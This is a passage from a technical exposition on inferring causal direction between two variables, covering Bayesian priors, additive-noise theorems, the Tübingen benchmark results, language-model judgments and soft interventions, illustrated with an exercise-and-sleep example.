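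Chalupka and colleagues dispute the reasoning behind score equivalence. The proofs show that the reversed model always has some parameter values that fit the data equally well, but not that those values are equally plausible. If the model with sleep as the cause could reproduce the table only through a strange coincidence among its parameters, a Bayesian could reasonably consider that direction less likely. Score equivalence excludes this judgment by requiring both directions to receive the same score.

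### The limit for normally distributed variables

Lungu and colleagues prove that the Bayes factor also settles at a constant in the linear Gaussian case. Suppose that X→Y is true, X has variance v, and Y = wX + noise, where w is not zero and the noise has variance s. Let w′, v′ and s′ be the parameters of the Y→X model that describes the same distribution. If the prior densities π are smooth, the Bayes factor for X→Y converges to

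π(w, v, s | X→Y) / π(w′, v′, s′ | Y→X) × (w²v + s) / v

The last fraction, the variance of Y divided by the variance of X, corrects for how converting one set of parameters to the other stretches or compresses the parameter space. The number of observations does not appear in the formula.

In the example Y = X + noise, let X and the noise each have variance 1. In each model, the variances of the cause and the noise have the same prior, an inverse-gamma distribution with scale ½. The weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance equal to that of the noise. Lungu and colleagues use priors of this form. The formula then simplifies to the standard deviation of Y divided by that of X, which is √2, or about 1.41, in favour of X→Y.

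If we record sleep in units twice as large, the ratio falls to 0.71 and the same data favour Y→X. Lowering the shape parameter of the inverse-gamma prior on the cause's variance by ½ turns the full prior into a BGe prior, and the Bayes factor is then 1 in any units.

Lungu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew the true direction. With one choice of prior, the ratio of the true model's posterior probability to the reversed model's settled below 1, so the analysis favoured the reversed model however much data they added.

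A posterior probability that settles away from one half does not reveal the direction. Lungu and colleagues point out that the limit depends on the true parameters as well as the priors. Without knowing those parameters, nobody can tell whether the true-direction model should end up above or below one half.

More data does settle whether X and Y are linked. In the example, each observation shrinks the evidence for independence relative to X→Y by a factor of about e^0.35 ≈ 1.4. If X and Y are instead independent, the posterior probability of independence approaches 1, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n for n observations. With interventional data, the posterior probability of the true direction approaches 1 exponentially fast.

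### How uniform priors give the direction away

Bayes factors such as 25/24 would be meaningful if real tables arose the way the prior describes. For example, suppose exercise is the cause in half of a large number of towns and sleep is the cause in the other half, with each mechanism drawn independently from a uniform distribution. Among the towns with a table very close to ours, exercise would be the cause in about 25 out of 49.

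In such a world, the effect tends to be closer to an even split than the cause. The share of people who sleep well is a weighted average,

P(Y=1) = P(X=1) P(Y=1|X=1) + P(X=0) P(Y=1|X=0)

and averaging two independent numbers pulls the result towards the middle. If exercise is the cause, the share who exercise has a variance of 1/12 across towns, while the share who sleep well has a variance of 1/18. Le Priol and colleagues show that the best rule is simply to call the variable with the more uniform marginal the effect. In the first town that is sleep, which is split exactly in half.

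Chalupka and colleagues estimate that this rule errs about 40% of the time when both variables have two values, compared with 50% for guessing. With ten values each, it errs less than 0.1% of the time. With more values, the effect's marginal is an average of more conditional distributions, which brings it closer to uniform. The density ratio also becomes more extreme. For K values, it is the product of the probabilities of Y's values divided by the same product for X, all raised to the power K − 1. If one product is twice the other, the Bayes factor is 2 for two values and 512 for ten.

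This matters when testing a method on simulated data. Drawing each mechanism from a uniform distribution, as Bengio and colleagues did, leaves a clue to the direction in the observational data, even though the choice looks neutral. A method could score well by using that clue, then fail on real data that lack it. Le Priol and colleagues therefore also test a prior that puts a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1/K on the joint table. This gives the marginals of the cause and the effect the same uniform prior, so the observational data contain no such clue. The choice of prior also affects which model learns faster after an intervention.

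Chalupka and colleagues also trained a neural network to choose among six structures, including ones with a confounder. It misclassified about a quarter of the tables when each variable had two values, but only 85 out of 10,000 when each had ten. When they drew the test tables from a range of more complicated priors, the average number of errors rose to 201. They acknowledge that any table in which the variables are dependent could have come from five of the six structures.

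### Independent mechanisms as evidence of direction

Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2024), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, argue that a prior can legitimately contain information about causal direction. If exercise affects sleep, knowing how many people exercise should not help us predict how exercise affects sleep. The prior for the X→Y model should therefore treat P(X) and P(Y|X) as independent, and the prior for the Y→X model should do the same for P(Y) and P(X|Y).

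Such a prior often stops being independent when we translate it into the other factorisation. Take the uniform prior for X→Y, and rewrite it in terms of q = P(Y=1), r = P(X=1|Y=1) and t = P(X=1|Y=0). Its density becomes

q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p)), where p = qr + (1 − q)t

The denominator depends on all three parameters, so learning how many people sleep well would change our beliefs about P(X|Y). Dhir and colleagues prove that if either prior does not remain independent when translated, the two models will have different marginal likelihoods on some data sets, which will therefore favour one direction.

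However, independence alone does not create a preference. Under Dirichlet(1,1,1,1), the translated density is 6q(1 − q), which involves only q, so the mechanisms are independent in both directions and the Bayes factor is always 1.

Dhir and colleagues accept that some errors are unavoidable. If the priors are correct and the directions equally likely, the probability of choosing the wrong one is

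½ (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of data sets that the two models imply. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The 40% error rate for uniform priors and two values corresponds to a distance of about 0.2.

#### The method and its results

For continuous variables, Dhir and colleagues model the effect as f(X, W) plus noise, where W is a hidden random input and f is an unknown function. A Gaussian process prior on f makes smooth functions more likely than jagged ones. A smooth curve that rises and then falls has one value of Y for each X, but two values of X for many values of Y. Modelling X given Y therefore takes a more complicated conditional distribution, and the prior gives such distributions less weight.

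They rescale both variables to have mean 0 and variance 1, so the units cannot affect the result. After this rescaling, linear Gaussian models with the same prior in both directions have equal marginal likelihoods. When they drew 100 data sets of 1,000 points each from their own prior, the method's estimated error rate was zero.

They then tested it on five collections of pairs that did not come from their prior. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where guessing would score 50 and a perfect method would score 100.

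| Pairs | Dhir and colleagues | Best of nine alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of real and simulated | 81.9 | 78.6 |
| Simulated with several kinds of noise | 97.7 | 96.0 |
| Simulated with neural networks | 98.9 | 94.3 |
| Simulated with Gaussian processes | 89.3 | 91.8 |
| 99 real pairs | 78.3 | 76.6 |

The method came first on four of the five collections, while the best alternative varied across collections. This is evidence that a flexible prior can be useful for many kinds of data. However, the margin on the real pairs is small, and a score of 78.3 still leaves considerable uncertainty about any single pair.

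Dhir and colleagues also tested each part of the score alone. On the pairs simulated with neural networks, comparing only the marginals gave 42.6 and comparing only the conditionals gave 70.3, so both were needed to reach the full score's 98.9. On the real pairs, the marginals alone gave 75.7 and the conditionals alone gave 36.2, which is worse than guessing. Most of the method's success on real pairs may therefore come from differences in the shapes of the two marginals rather than how one variable depends on the other.

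#### The answer is only as good as the prior

The main objection is that when both models can represent every distribution, only the prior can separate them in the long run. In the exercise example, we can reverse the preferred direction by changing the prior on the cause's marginal while keeping the mechanisms independent and the conditionals uniform:

| Prior density of p = P(cause = 1) | Bayes factor for X→Y, 100 people | Limit |
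|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform, K2) | 1.040 | 25/24 |
| 6p(1 − p) (BDe) | 1 | 1 |
| 30p²(1 − p)² | 0.963 | 24/25 |

The third prior expresses a slightly stronger, and reasonable, belief that the cause is split fairly evenly. Under this prior, the causal direction that scores lower with K2 scores higher instead, for every table and any number of respondents.

Chalupka and colleagues also say that a suitable choice of nature's prior would make their rule wrong every time. In their simulations with randomly chosen priors, the average error rate rose only slightly as the priors became more complicated, but it varied more from one prior to another. They tentatively explain this by saying that the rule works well on average when the prior on the cause's marginal matches the prior on the conditionals. The third prior in the table breaks that condition.

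Dhir and colleagues agree that their method depends on how well the prior matches reality, but argue that methods with strict guarantees have the same weakness. For example, a guarantee that holds only for additive noise does not help when the noise is not additive. This is a fair defence of their approach against those methods, but the direction still cannot be identified from the data alone.

They also prove that when the prior is only slightly wrong, the error rate the model predicts is close to the true one. The gap is at most half the sum of two total variation distances between the real distribution of data sets and the model's, one for each direction. Calculating this bound would require knowing how nature generates causes and effects. In practice, researchers have to check their priors on pairs whose direction they already know, and assume that new pairs are similar.

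## Benchmarks: inferring direction from observational data with extra assumptions

The priors discussed so far make some distributions less likely under one model than the other, but they rule none out. A stricter approach allows only mechanisms of a certain form, such as a function of the cause plus independent noise. If the true mechanism has this form and no mechanism of this form in the reverse direction produces the same distribution, the reversed model will fit both training and test data worse.

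### A case where only one direction fits

Let X and Y again be scores for exercise and sleep quality. Suppose X is uniform between −1 and 1, and Y = X + noise, where the noise is independent of X and also uniform between −1 and 1.

Among people with a given exercise score, sleep scores always cover an interval of width 2. In the other direction, the width changes:

| Sleep score Y | Possible exercise scores X | Width |
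|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.2 |

Someone with a sleep score of 1.8 must have an exercise score of at least 0.8, because the noise cannot add more than 1.

A reversed additive-noise model has the form X = g(Y) + M, with M independent of Y. Changing Y then shifts the interval of possible X values without changing its width, so no function g can reproduce these widths, which vary with Y.

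We can also calculate how much worse the reversed model fits, using log loss with probability densities because the variables are continuous. The joint density here is 1/4 wherever it is not zero, so the X→Y model has a log loss of ln 4 = 1.386 nats. A best-fitting reversed additive-noise model has g(Y) = Y/2. Its log loss is the entropy of Y (1.193) plus the entropy of the residual X − Y/2 (0.5), or 1.693 nats in total. The gap of 0.307 nats equals the mutual information between Y and the residual, a measure of dependence that is zero only for independent variables.

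A Y→X model with no restriction on its mechanism would still reach 1.386.

### Three theorems and their exceptions

#### Linear mechanisms with non-normal noise

A linear mechanism with independent noise reveals the direction unless the cause and the noise are both normal, as Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006. For two variables, this follows from a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s: if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums must be normal.

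Suppose Y = wX + N, where w is not zero, and we try to fit a reversed model X = bY + M. The noise in the reversed model is then

M = (1 − bw)X − bN

If either X or N dropped out of this sum, M would be a multiple of the other, and so would not be independent of Y, which depends on both. So M can be independent of Y only if both X and N appear in it. They also both appear in Y, so by the theorem, both must be normal. If either is not, no reversed linear model has independent noise.

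The result does not depend on units, because multiplying a variable by a constant does not change whether it is normally distributed. But if both distributions are close to normal, detecting the difference between the two directions may take a lot of data.

#### Nonlinear mechanisms with additive noise

Hoyer and colleagues (2009) extended the idea to Y = f(X) + N, where f can be any function and N is noise. If f is nonlinear, the direction is usually identifiable even when the cause and the noise are both normally distributed. *Distinguishing Cause from Effect Using Observational Data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with Y = tanh(X) + N, where tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. The distribution of Y given X shifts as X changes but keeps its shape, while the distribution of X given Y also changes shape as Y changes.

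The best-known exception is the linear case in which the cause and the noise are both normally distributed. Zhang and Hyvärinen showed in 2009 that every exception falls into one of five classes. Their result also implies that there are no exceptions when f takes the same value at two different points, for example when its curve rises and then falls.

#### Normal noise with equal variances

The equal-variance theorem of Peters and Bühlmann (2014) identifies the causal direction in linear models with normal noise, which neither of the theorems above does. With two variables, suppose X causes Y, and X and the noise both have variance v. Then Y = wX + noise has variance (w² + 1)v, which is larger than v unless w is zero, so the effect is the variable with the larger variance.

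This rule depends on the units, as the earlier example of rescaled sleep scores showed. It can also make simulated benchmarks far too easy, because many simulations give all the noise terms similar variances. In a chain of ten variables where each is the previous one plus noise of variance 1, the variances run from 1 to 10, so sorting by variance recovers the whole causal order. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald called this pattern varsortability in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021). They found that several algorithms that did well on simulated data did much worse once the variables were standardised, meaning rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

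Researchers now often standardise their data first. *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (Klippert, Huynh and Marx, 2026) standardises all its data sets. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) leaves three methods out of its test on real pairs because those methods cannot determine the direction of a standardised pair.

### If the mechanism has a different form

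All three theorems assume that the true mechanism has the stated form. They also assume that there is no confounder, no feedback between the variables and no selection of who enters the data. The uniform example shows how much depends on the first assumption. Exactly the same data would arise if sleep affected exercise by the rule

X = Y/2 + (1 − |Y|/2) M

where M is uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of Y, and Y has the same marginal distribution as before. A method that assumes additive noise would then conclude, wrongly and with great confidence, that exercise affects sleep.

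This rule is a location-scale noise model, which has the general form Y = f(X) + g(X)N and lets the cause change the spread of the effect as well as its average. According to Klippert and colleagues, the direction is identifiable within this class except in pathological cases. The uniform example is one of those cases, since a location-scale model fits it perfectly in both directions. Widening the class covers more real mechanisms but also gives the reversed model more ways to fit, and if the noise can enter in any way, both directions always fit.

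Mooij and colleagues therefore call it an empirical assumption that if additive noise fits in only one direction, that direction is likely to be causal. The assumption fails only if the distribution of the true cause matches the mechanism in a special way. In the example, the spread of exercise scores would have to shrink in exact proportion to the density of sleep scores. They consider such coincidences unlikely but cannot say how unlikely. One way to find out is to test the methods on real pairs whose causal direction we already know.

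### How the methods choose a direction

The original additive-noise method of Hoyer and colleagues works as follows:

1. Fit a curve that predicts Y from X, and compute the residuals (the differences between the actual and predicted values).
2. Measure how strongly the residuals depend on X.
3. Do the same with X and Y swapped.
4. Choose the direction in which the dependence is weaker.

The usual measure of dependence is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect any kind of dependence given enough data. Mooij and colleagues proved that a version of this method finds the right direction as the amount of data grows to infinity, provided that an additive-noise model fits in exactly one direction.

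The last step always produces an answer, even when neither direction fits. *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery* (Prakash, Xia and Erosheva, 2026) recommends testing each direction separately instead. If the tests reject only one direction, the other is the better candidate. If they reject both, an assumption is probably wrong. If they reject neither, there may be too little data, or the direction may not be identifiable. Prakash and colleagues also reviewed existing methods, software and applications, and found that most gave little or no account of uncertainty.

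#### Entropy

Instead of testing for independence, one can add the entropy of the supposed cause to the entropy of the residuals and choose the direction with the smaller total. In the uniform example, the totals are 1.386 for X→Y and 1.693 for Y→X.

Information-geometric causal inference (IGCI) also compares entropies, but it was designed for relationships without noise. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Y = X². The values of Y cluster near 0, where the curve is flat, so Y has an entropy of −0.307 nats, compared with 0 for X. (The entropy of a continuous variable can be negative.) IGCI calls the variable with the lower entropy the effect, on the assumption that the distribution of the cause is unrelated to where the curve is steep or flat. The answer depends on how one first rescales the variables, commonly either to run from 0 to 1 or to have a variance of 1.

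#### Description length

Other methods look for the direction with the shorter description. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. If X causes Y, and P(X) and P(Y|X) contain no information about each other, then up to a constant

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X|Y))

No algorithm can compute K for every object, so these methods instead use a description length they can compute, usually the number of bits needed to store a model plus the number needed to store the data using that model. With unrestricted models, the second number would be the same in both directions, so any preference for one direction has to come from the number of bits needed to store the model or from limits on which models are available.

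Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, argue that earlier methods measured the description length of the cause badly. Used on its own, that part of four earlier methods was barely better than guessing. Their replacement asks how many bits it takes to store the values of the cause to a sensible precision. For N values, the length is

N × (d/2) × log₂(1/D)

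Here D is the average squared error allowed in the stored values, set by a standard rule for choosing the bin width of a histogram, and d is the information dimension, which is 1 for a continuous variable and 0 for a discrete one. For 1,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rule gives bins of width 0.1 and D = 0.1²/12, so each value takes about 5.1 bits. The method describes the effect given the cause using the best of several simple curves, with normally distributed residuals.

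### The Tübingen cause-effect pairs

The standard test for these methods is the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a collection of pairs of variables from real data sets. Mooij and colleagues published the first full version with their 2016 comparison. It contained 100 pairs from 37 data sets in fields such as meteorology, biology, medicine, engineering and economics, and the collection has since grown to 108. Examples include the altitude and temperature of weather stations, the age and height of people, and the horsepower and fuel consumption of cars.

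The compilers used what they knew about each pair to decide which variable was the cause, and they published their reasons. Some pairs are less clear than altitude and temperature, and the project's web page, *Database with cause-effect pairs*, warns that some of the stated directions could be wrong.

Several pairs can come from the same data set. One data set on abalone, a kind of sea snail, links age to several measures of weight that are all strongly correlated with each other. A method that gets one of these right will probably get the others right too. Each data set therefore has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its pairs, and the weighted accuracy is

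(total weight of the pairs answered correctly) / (total weight of all pairs)

The weights can change which method ranks first. Blöbaum and colleagues tested FoundCause, a neural network trained on simulated data sets with known causal graphs. It got 78 of 102 pairs right, or 76.5%, but its weighted accuracy was 68.4%. SLOPPY, a description-length method, had a lower unweighted accuracy (60.3%) but a higher weighted accuracy (69.8%).

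### Results in 2016

Mooij and colleagues compared 37 variants of additive-noise methods and IGCI on the 95 pairs in which both variables are single numbers. The original additive-noise method from 2009 had a weighted accuracy of 63% ± 10%. A variant that used entropy reached 69% ± 10%, but the difference was not statistically significant. On simulated data, the additive-noise methods that used HSIC scored up to 85%, even though the noise was not exactly additive.

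Results for IGCI varied widely. Earlier papers reported accuracies of around 80% on smaller versions of the collection, but the same methods did worse on the larger one. With variables rescaled to run from 0 to 1, adding random noise with a standard deviation of one billionth reduced the accuracy of two of the original IGCI versions to chance.

Such a tiny change matters because real measurements are rounded and many values occur more than once. The entropy used for continuous variables is minus infinity when a variable can take only a finite number of values, and estimators differ in how they handle repeated values. One estimator that ignored them did worse than chance on the real pairs but well on the simulated ones. The methods' results depended partly on how the data had been recorded.

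### Results in 2025 and 2026

Ten years later, the best weighted accuracies are between 70% and 80%. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) reports overall accuracies of 54.1% and 66.3% for two versions of a likelihood-ratio test on 98 pairs. The pairs whose direction the test could not determine had an average correlation of 0.49, which may mean that many were close to linear. That would fit the theory, since nearly linear relationships are hard for methods that rely on curvature.

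The rate-distortion method of Brogueira and Figueiredo scored 71.9%. SLOPE, an older description-length method, scored 73.3% in the same comparison. Three other rules for choosing the bin width gave accuracies of 67% to 68%.

Klippert and colleagues introduced LOSCAR in October 2026. It fits a location-scale model using a neural network pretrained on many data tables, then tests whether the rescaled residuals are independent of the supposed cause. LOSCAR averaged 90.0% accuracy over 19 benchmarks, including 100% on several sets of simulated pairs, but it scored only 71.7% on the Tübingen pairs. The theorems' guarantees apply when the data meet their conditions, but many real pairs apparently do not meet them.

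The rate-distortion method did well on the real pairs but was right only 6% of the time on simulated pairs with uniform multiplicative noise. Accuracy that far below 50% means the method found a strong asymmetry but consistently inferred the wrong causal direction from it.

#### The exchangeability approach

*Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025) questions the usual assumption that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It proposes the weaker assumption of exchangeability, under which the probability of the data does not depend on the order of the observations. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two urns with different shares of black balls, then draws from it repeatedly, putting each ball back. The order of the colours does not matter, but the draws are not independent, because the first few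 give information about which urn was picked. In a real data set, the unknown mechanism corresponds to the urn.

They judged that 74.4% of the Tübingen data fit this description better than the usual one, and that another 15.3% were time series, where the order matters. They then simulated pairs by drawing a new mechanism for each data set and trained a neural network, SynthNN, only on these simulations. SynthNN was competitive with other leading methods on the real pairs.

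This suggests that the simulations resemble real data in useful ways. However, the simulated pairs were weighted to match statistics of the Tübingen collection, so the benchmark is not a fully independent test. Exchangeability alone also cannot reveal the direction of a single pair. The Causal de Finetti theorem, which their model extends, helps find direction when data come from many settings with different mechanisms, and each Tübingen pair supplies only one setting. Within a single pair, SynthNN has to rely on what its training data made likely, much as a Bayesian method relies on its prior.

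### What the accuracy figures leave open

#### The same method can score very differently

Several teams tested the same methods on the Tübingen pairs in 2026. The table gives weighted accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Klippert and colleagues | Brogueira and Figueiredo | Blöbaum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCHE (location-scale model) | 77.3 | 53.0 | – |
| bQCD (description length) | 77.1 | 69.6 | – |
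| RECI (regression error) | – | 70.5 | 63.7 |
| FoundCause (pretrained network) | 61.0 | – | 68.4 |
| CDFM (pretrained network) | 62.3 | – | 57.4 |

ROCHE was the best method in some comparisons and close to guessing in others, depending on which team ran it. The teams used slightly different sets of pairs and may have prepared the data and set up each program differently. The differences between the teams' results are as large as most of the gaps between competing methods.

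*One Ruler* (Stienstra, 2026), a preliminary working paper, traces some of the published figures to such choices. SLOPE's published accuracy is 82.4%. It scored 77.2% when it had to give an answer for all 100 pairs in the SLOPE paper's version of the collection, and 81.7% when the two pairs on which it had abstained were left out. Two pairs can matter this much because a pair carries nearly 3% of the total weight if it is the only one from its data set.

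RECI chooses the direction with the smaller prediction error, although earlier examples showed that this error is a poor guide to causal direction in general. The method depends on rescaling both variables to run from 0 to 1 and on fitting a simple curve. Stienstra found that a more flexible curve fitted both directions equally well, and RECI then did no better than chance.

#### There are too few pairs

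If the 37 data sets count as 37 independent trials, the measured accuracy of a method whose true accuracy is 70% has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points. Most of the recent scores are within two standard errors of each other. Mooij and colleagues estimated that they would need about 120 independent pairs for an accuracy of 65% to be significantly better than chance, after correcting for having tried 37 methods. Researchers have since tried many more methods on the same pairs, so it is more likely that one will do well by luck.

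The scores still suggest that real data contain some information about direction. Methods built on different principles score around 70%, and it would be surprising if they all did so by chance.

#### The clue may be how people measured the variables

Causes in the Tübingen collection tend to have fewer distinct values than effects. People often record age in whole years, for example. A method could exploit this difference without detecting anything about the mechanism. To check for this, Brogueira and Figueiredo tested their method on only the pairs in which both variables had many distinct values, about 39% of the total weight. It did at least as well on these pairs as on the full set, with areas under the ROC curve of 84.5 and 82.0 respectively, so it does not rely only on how coarse the measurements are.

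Stienstra tested a simple method that sorts one variable by the other and measures how well an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the result. It scored 74.7%. Replacing every value with its rank, which keeps the order but flattens both marginals, lowered the score by 16 points. Much of the signal therefore came from the shapes of the marginals, which depend on the measurement scale. Recording fuel use as litres per kilometre instead of kilometres per litre would change the shape of its distribution, but not whether horsepower affects it. Similarly, the score used by Dhir and colleagues worked almost as well on real pairs when it used the marginals alone.

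#### Every pair has a direction to find

The collection contains only pairs in which, according to its compilers, one variable affects the other. A method's accuracy therefore measures how well it chooses between two causal directions when one of them is right. Whether the method would detect a correlation produced entirely by a confounder, like shift work in the earlier example, remains untested.

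Some methods can still infer direction when a confounder is present alongside a real effect. LOSCAR scored 82% on simulated pairs of this kind and 79% on similar pairs without a confounder. Mooij and colleagues saw similar robustness in 2016 but did not claim that their methods could distinguish confounding from causation, which is often the main question for a new pair of variables.

The collection also doesn't help much with the exercise table. Most of these methods need variables with many possible values, and Klippert and colleagues excluded pairs with a yes-or-no variable.

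### Language models that judge pairs by name

The highest accuracy on the Tübingen pairs came from a method that does not use the data. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues gave language models the names of the two variables and asked which was more likely to cause the other. GPT-4 reached 97% accuracy. Choi, Cundy and colleagues had tried a similar approach with an earlier model, GPT-3, in *LMPriors* (2022).

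The result does not conflict with the proof that the two directions fit equally well, because the models received no measurements. A model trained on text about mountains and weather can answer that altitude affects temperature, and shuffling the numbers in the file or swapping the two columns would not change its answer. Renaming the variables X and Y would make the names useless without changing how much information the data contain.

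The benchmark has been public for years, so some of the correct answers may also come from memorization. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 could complete parts of the benchmark's variable list from memory.

Part of the knowledge in the text came from interventions. For example, a language model asked about exercise and sleep can draw on reports of trials in which researchers assigned some people to exercise and compared their sleep with that of other participants. The model can therefore be a good source of prior probabilities when people have already studied a question. There may be no such reports for a pair of variables that nobody has studied, such as the activity of two newly discovered genes.

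## Proof that a soft intervention on one variable settles the direction

To find the causal direction between two variables that nobody has studied, someone has to intervene. A soft intervention on one variable is enough if there is no confounder, we have baseline data, and we know which variable the intervention targets.

### The free gym passes

Suppose the free gym passes raise the share of people who exercise from 40% to 80%.

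If exercise causes sleep, the passes change P(X) but not P(Y|X). Three quarters of exercisers and a third of non-exercisers still sleep well. But the share of exercisers has risen to 0.8, so the share of good sleepers rises to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

If sleep causes exercise, the passes change P(X|Y), and half of all people still sleep well. For instance, 90% of good sleepers and 70% of bad sleepers might now exercise. The exercisers include many bad sleepers who exercise only because of the passes, so the share of exercisers who sleep well falls to 0.45 / 0.8 = 0.5625.

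| | Baseline | After passes, if exercise causes sleep | After passes, if sleep causes exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X=1) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(Y=1 given X=1) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| P(Y=1 given X=0) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| P(Y=1) | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| P(X=1 given Y=1) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(X=1 given Y=0) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

In both cases, the intervention changes one part of the true factorisation but both parts of the reversed one. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) proves that this holds for any pair of linked variables, apart from exact coincidences.

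The passes also break the tie in log loss. Suppose we fit both models to a large baseline survey, then use a large survey from after the passes to refit only the parameters that describe how people come to exercise. These are P(X) in the X→Y model and P(X|Y) in the Y→X model. The log losses on the new survey, in nats, are:

| What is true | X→Y model | Y→X model |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise causes sleep | 1.078 | 1.134 |
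| Sleep causes exercise | 1.231 | 1.161 |

The true-direction model now fits better in both cases. If we refitted every parameter, the two models would again fit equally well, as the counting proof shows, so the evidence about direction comes from holding the other mechanism fixed.

*Bayesian Causal Induction* (Ortega, 2011) works through a Bayesian version with a hard intervention, and its key probabilities happen to match those in the exercise table. The two directions start with equal probability. Observing that a random person exercises and sleeps well leaves them equal, because both models give that combination the same probability. The X→Y model gives a probability of 0.75 that a person made to exercise sleeps well, and the Y→X model gives 0.5. If a random person is made to exercise and sleeps well, the probability of X→Y therefore rises to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 60%. Repeating the intervention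 on more people would keep adding evidence, whereas the Bayes factor from observational data stalled at 25/24.

### Why both directions cannot explain the change

Let P and P′ be the distributions before and after the passes. If the passes changed only how exercise is determined, the X→Y model requires P′(Y|X) = P(Y|X), and the Y→X model requires P′(Y) = P(Y).

Suppose that both conditions hold. Write a for the share of exercisers who sleep well and b for the share of other people who do. These are the same in both surveys, so

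P(Y=1) = P(X=1) a + (1 − P(X=1)) b

P′(Y=1) = P′(X=1) a + (1 − P′(X=1)) b

The left-hand sides are equal, so subtracting one line from the other gives

(P′(X=1) − P(X=1)) × (a − b) = 0

If a = b, exercise and sleep are independent at baseline, and there is no direction to find. Otherwise, the share of people who exercise has not changed. Since a and b have not changed either, the whole table is the same. So for two linked yes-or-no variables, any soft intervention on X that changes the table rules out one of the two directions.

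### The intervention as a third variable

We can also show this in a way that works for larger graphs. We put the answers from both surveys into one file and add a column F, which is 0 for answers from before the passes and 1 for answers from after them. F is the switch that Eberhardt and Scheines use to represent an intervention, so its only arrow points into X, and neither exercise nor sleep affects it.

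The two hypotheses are now F→X→Y and F→X←Y. They have the same skeleton, but only F→X←Y contains a v-structure, so they imply different independences:

| Graph | F and Y overall | F and Y among people with the same X |
|---|---|---|
| F→X→Y | Dependent | Independent |
| F→X←Y | Independent | Dependent |

If F and Y are dependent overall, the share of good sleepers differs between the two surveys. If F and Y are independent among people with the same X, the share of good sleepers among exercisers is the same in both surveys, and so is the share among non-exercisers. These are the patterns in the first table.

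Street noise helped orient the arrow between exercise and sleep in the same way, without any intervention. Scheines, in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, gives an example from a 1968 study of more than 10,000 high-school seniors in Wisconsin. Students' sex was related to how much their parents encouraged them to go to college, but among students with the same level of encouragement, sex was independent of whether they planned to go. Encouragement cannot change a student's sex, so sex can stand in for F, and the independences match F→X→Y. Scheines concludes that encouragement affected students' plans and not the other way round.

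The argument depends on finding a suitable variable in the data and on the independence being real. Scheines also leaves out the students' socio-economic status to keep the example simple. Researchers who carry out an intervention themselves have better reason to believe that its arrow points where they think it does.

### From single changes to equivalence classes

The idea comes from economics. In 1990, Kevin Hoover tried to infer the direction of influence between variables such as employment and the money supply from how their statistics shifted after tax reforms and labour disputes.

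In *Causal Discovery from Changes*, Tian and Pearl (2001) proved that two graphs are indistinguishable after a change to a single variable's mechanism exactly when they have the same skeleton, the same v-structures and the same direct causes of that variable. Exercise (X) has no direct causes in X→Y but has one in Y→X, so a change in how people come to exercise distinguishes the two graphs.

Their proof substitutes one factorisation into the other. For two variables, both directions can explain a change in X only if

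P′(X|Y) / P(X|Y) = P′(X) / P(X)

The Y→X model can explain the change only if the passes multiply the share who exercise by the same factor among good sleepers, among bad sleepers and in the whole population. If exercise causes sleep, these factors are 1.5, 3 and 2 in the example, so the Y→X model cannot explain the change.

In 2007, Eberhardt and Scheines studied how many interventions on single variables it takes to identify a whole graph. But researchers often have too few interventions for that, and then need to know which graphs remain possible.

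*Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2012) shows how to tell whether hard interventions can distinguish two graphs. Two graphs are interventionally Markov equivalent for a given set of experiments if they allow the same combinations of distributions across those experiments. For hard interventions, we can check this by deleting the arrows into each experiment's targets and comparing what remains. When we set exercise (X) from outside, X→Y keeps its arrow and Y→X loses it. The two graphs are therefore not equivalent, and baseline data plus a hard intervention on either variable will distinguish them.

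Hauser and Bühlmann conjectured that soft interventions, even on several variables at once, would give the same classes. Yang and colleagues proved this in 2018. They add a variable like F to each graph for every intervention, with arrows into the intervention's targets. Their Theorem 3.9 shows that, with baseline data, two graphs are interventionally Markov equivalent exactly when these enlarged graphs have the same skeleton and v-structures. Their Corollary 3.12 then shows that, with baseline data and known targets, soft interventions distinguish exactly the same graphs as hard ones. Free gym passes can therefore reveal as much about direction as compulsory exercise, although they may need more people to do so.

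We have to analyse soft interventions differently from hard ones, because the target's own causes can still produce a correlation. In the example where sleep causes exercise, 56% of exercisers sleep well after the passes, compared with 25% of other people. Someone who mistook the passes for a hard intervention would conclude that exercise helps people sleep.

Yang and colleagues tested how this mistake affects accuracy in simulations with 10 and 20 variables. Some interventions weakened the influence of the target's causes tenfold, and others worked only half the time. Their algorithm recovered the graphs more accurately than an older version that assumed hard interventions. When the interventions were hard, the two algorithms were about equally accurate.

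### Two soft interventions without a baseline

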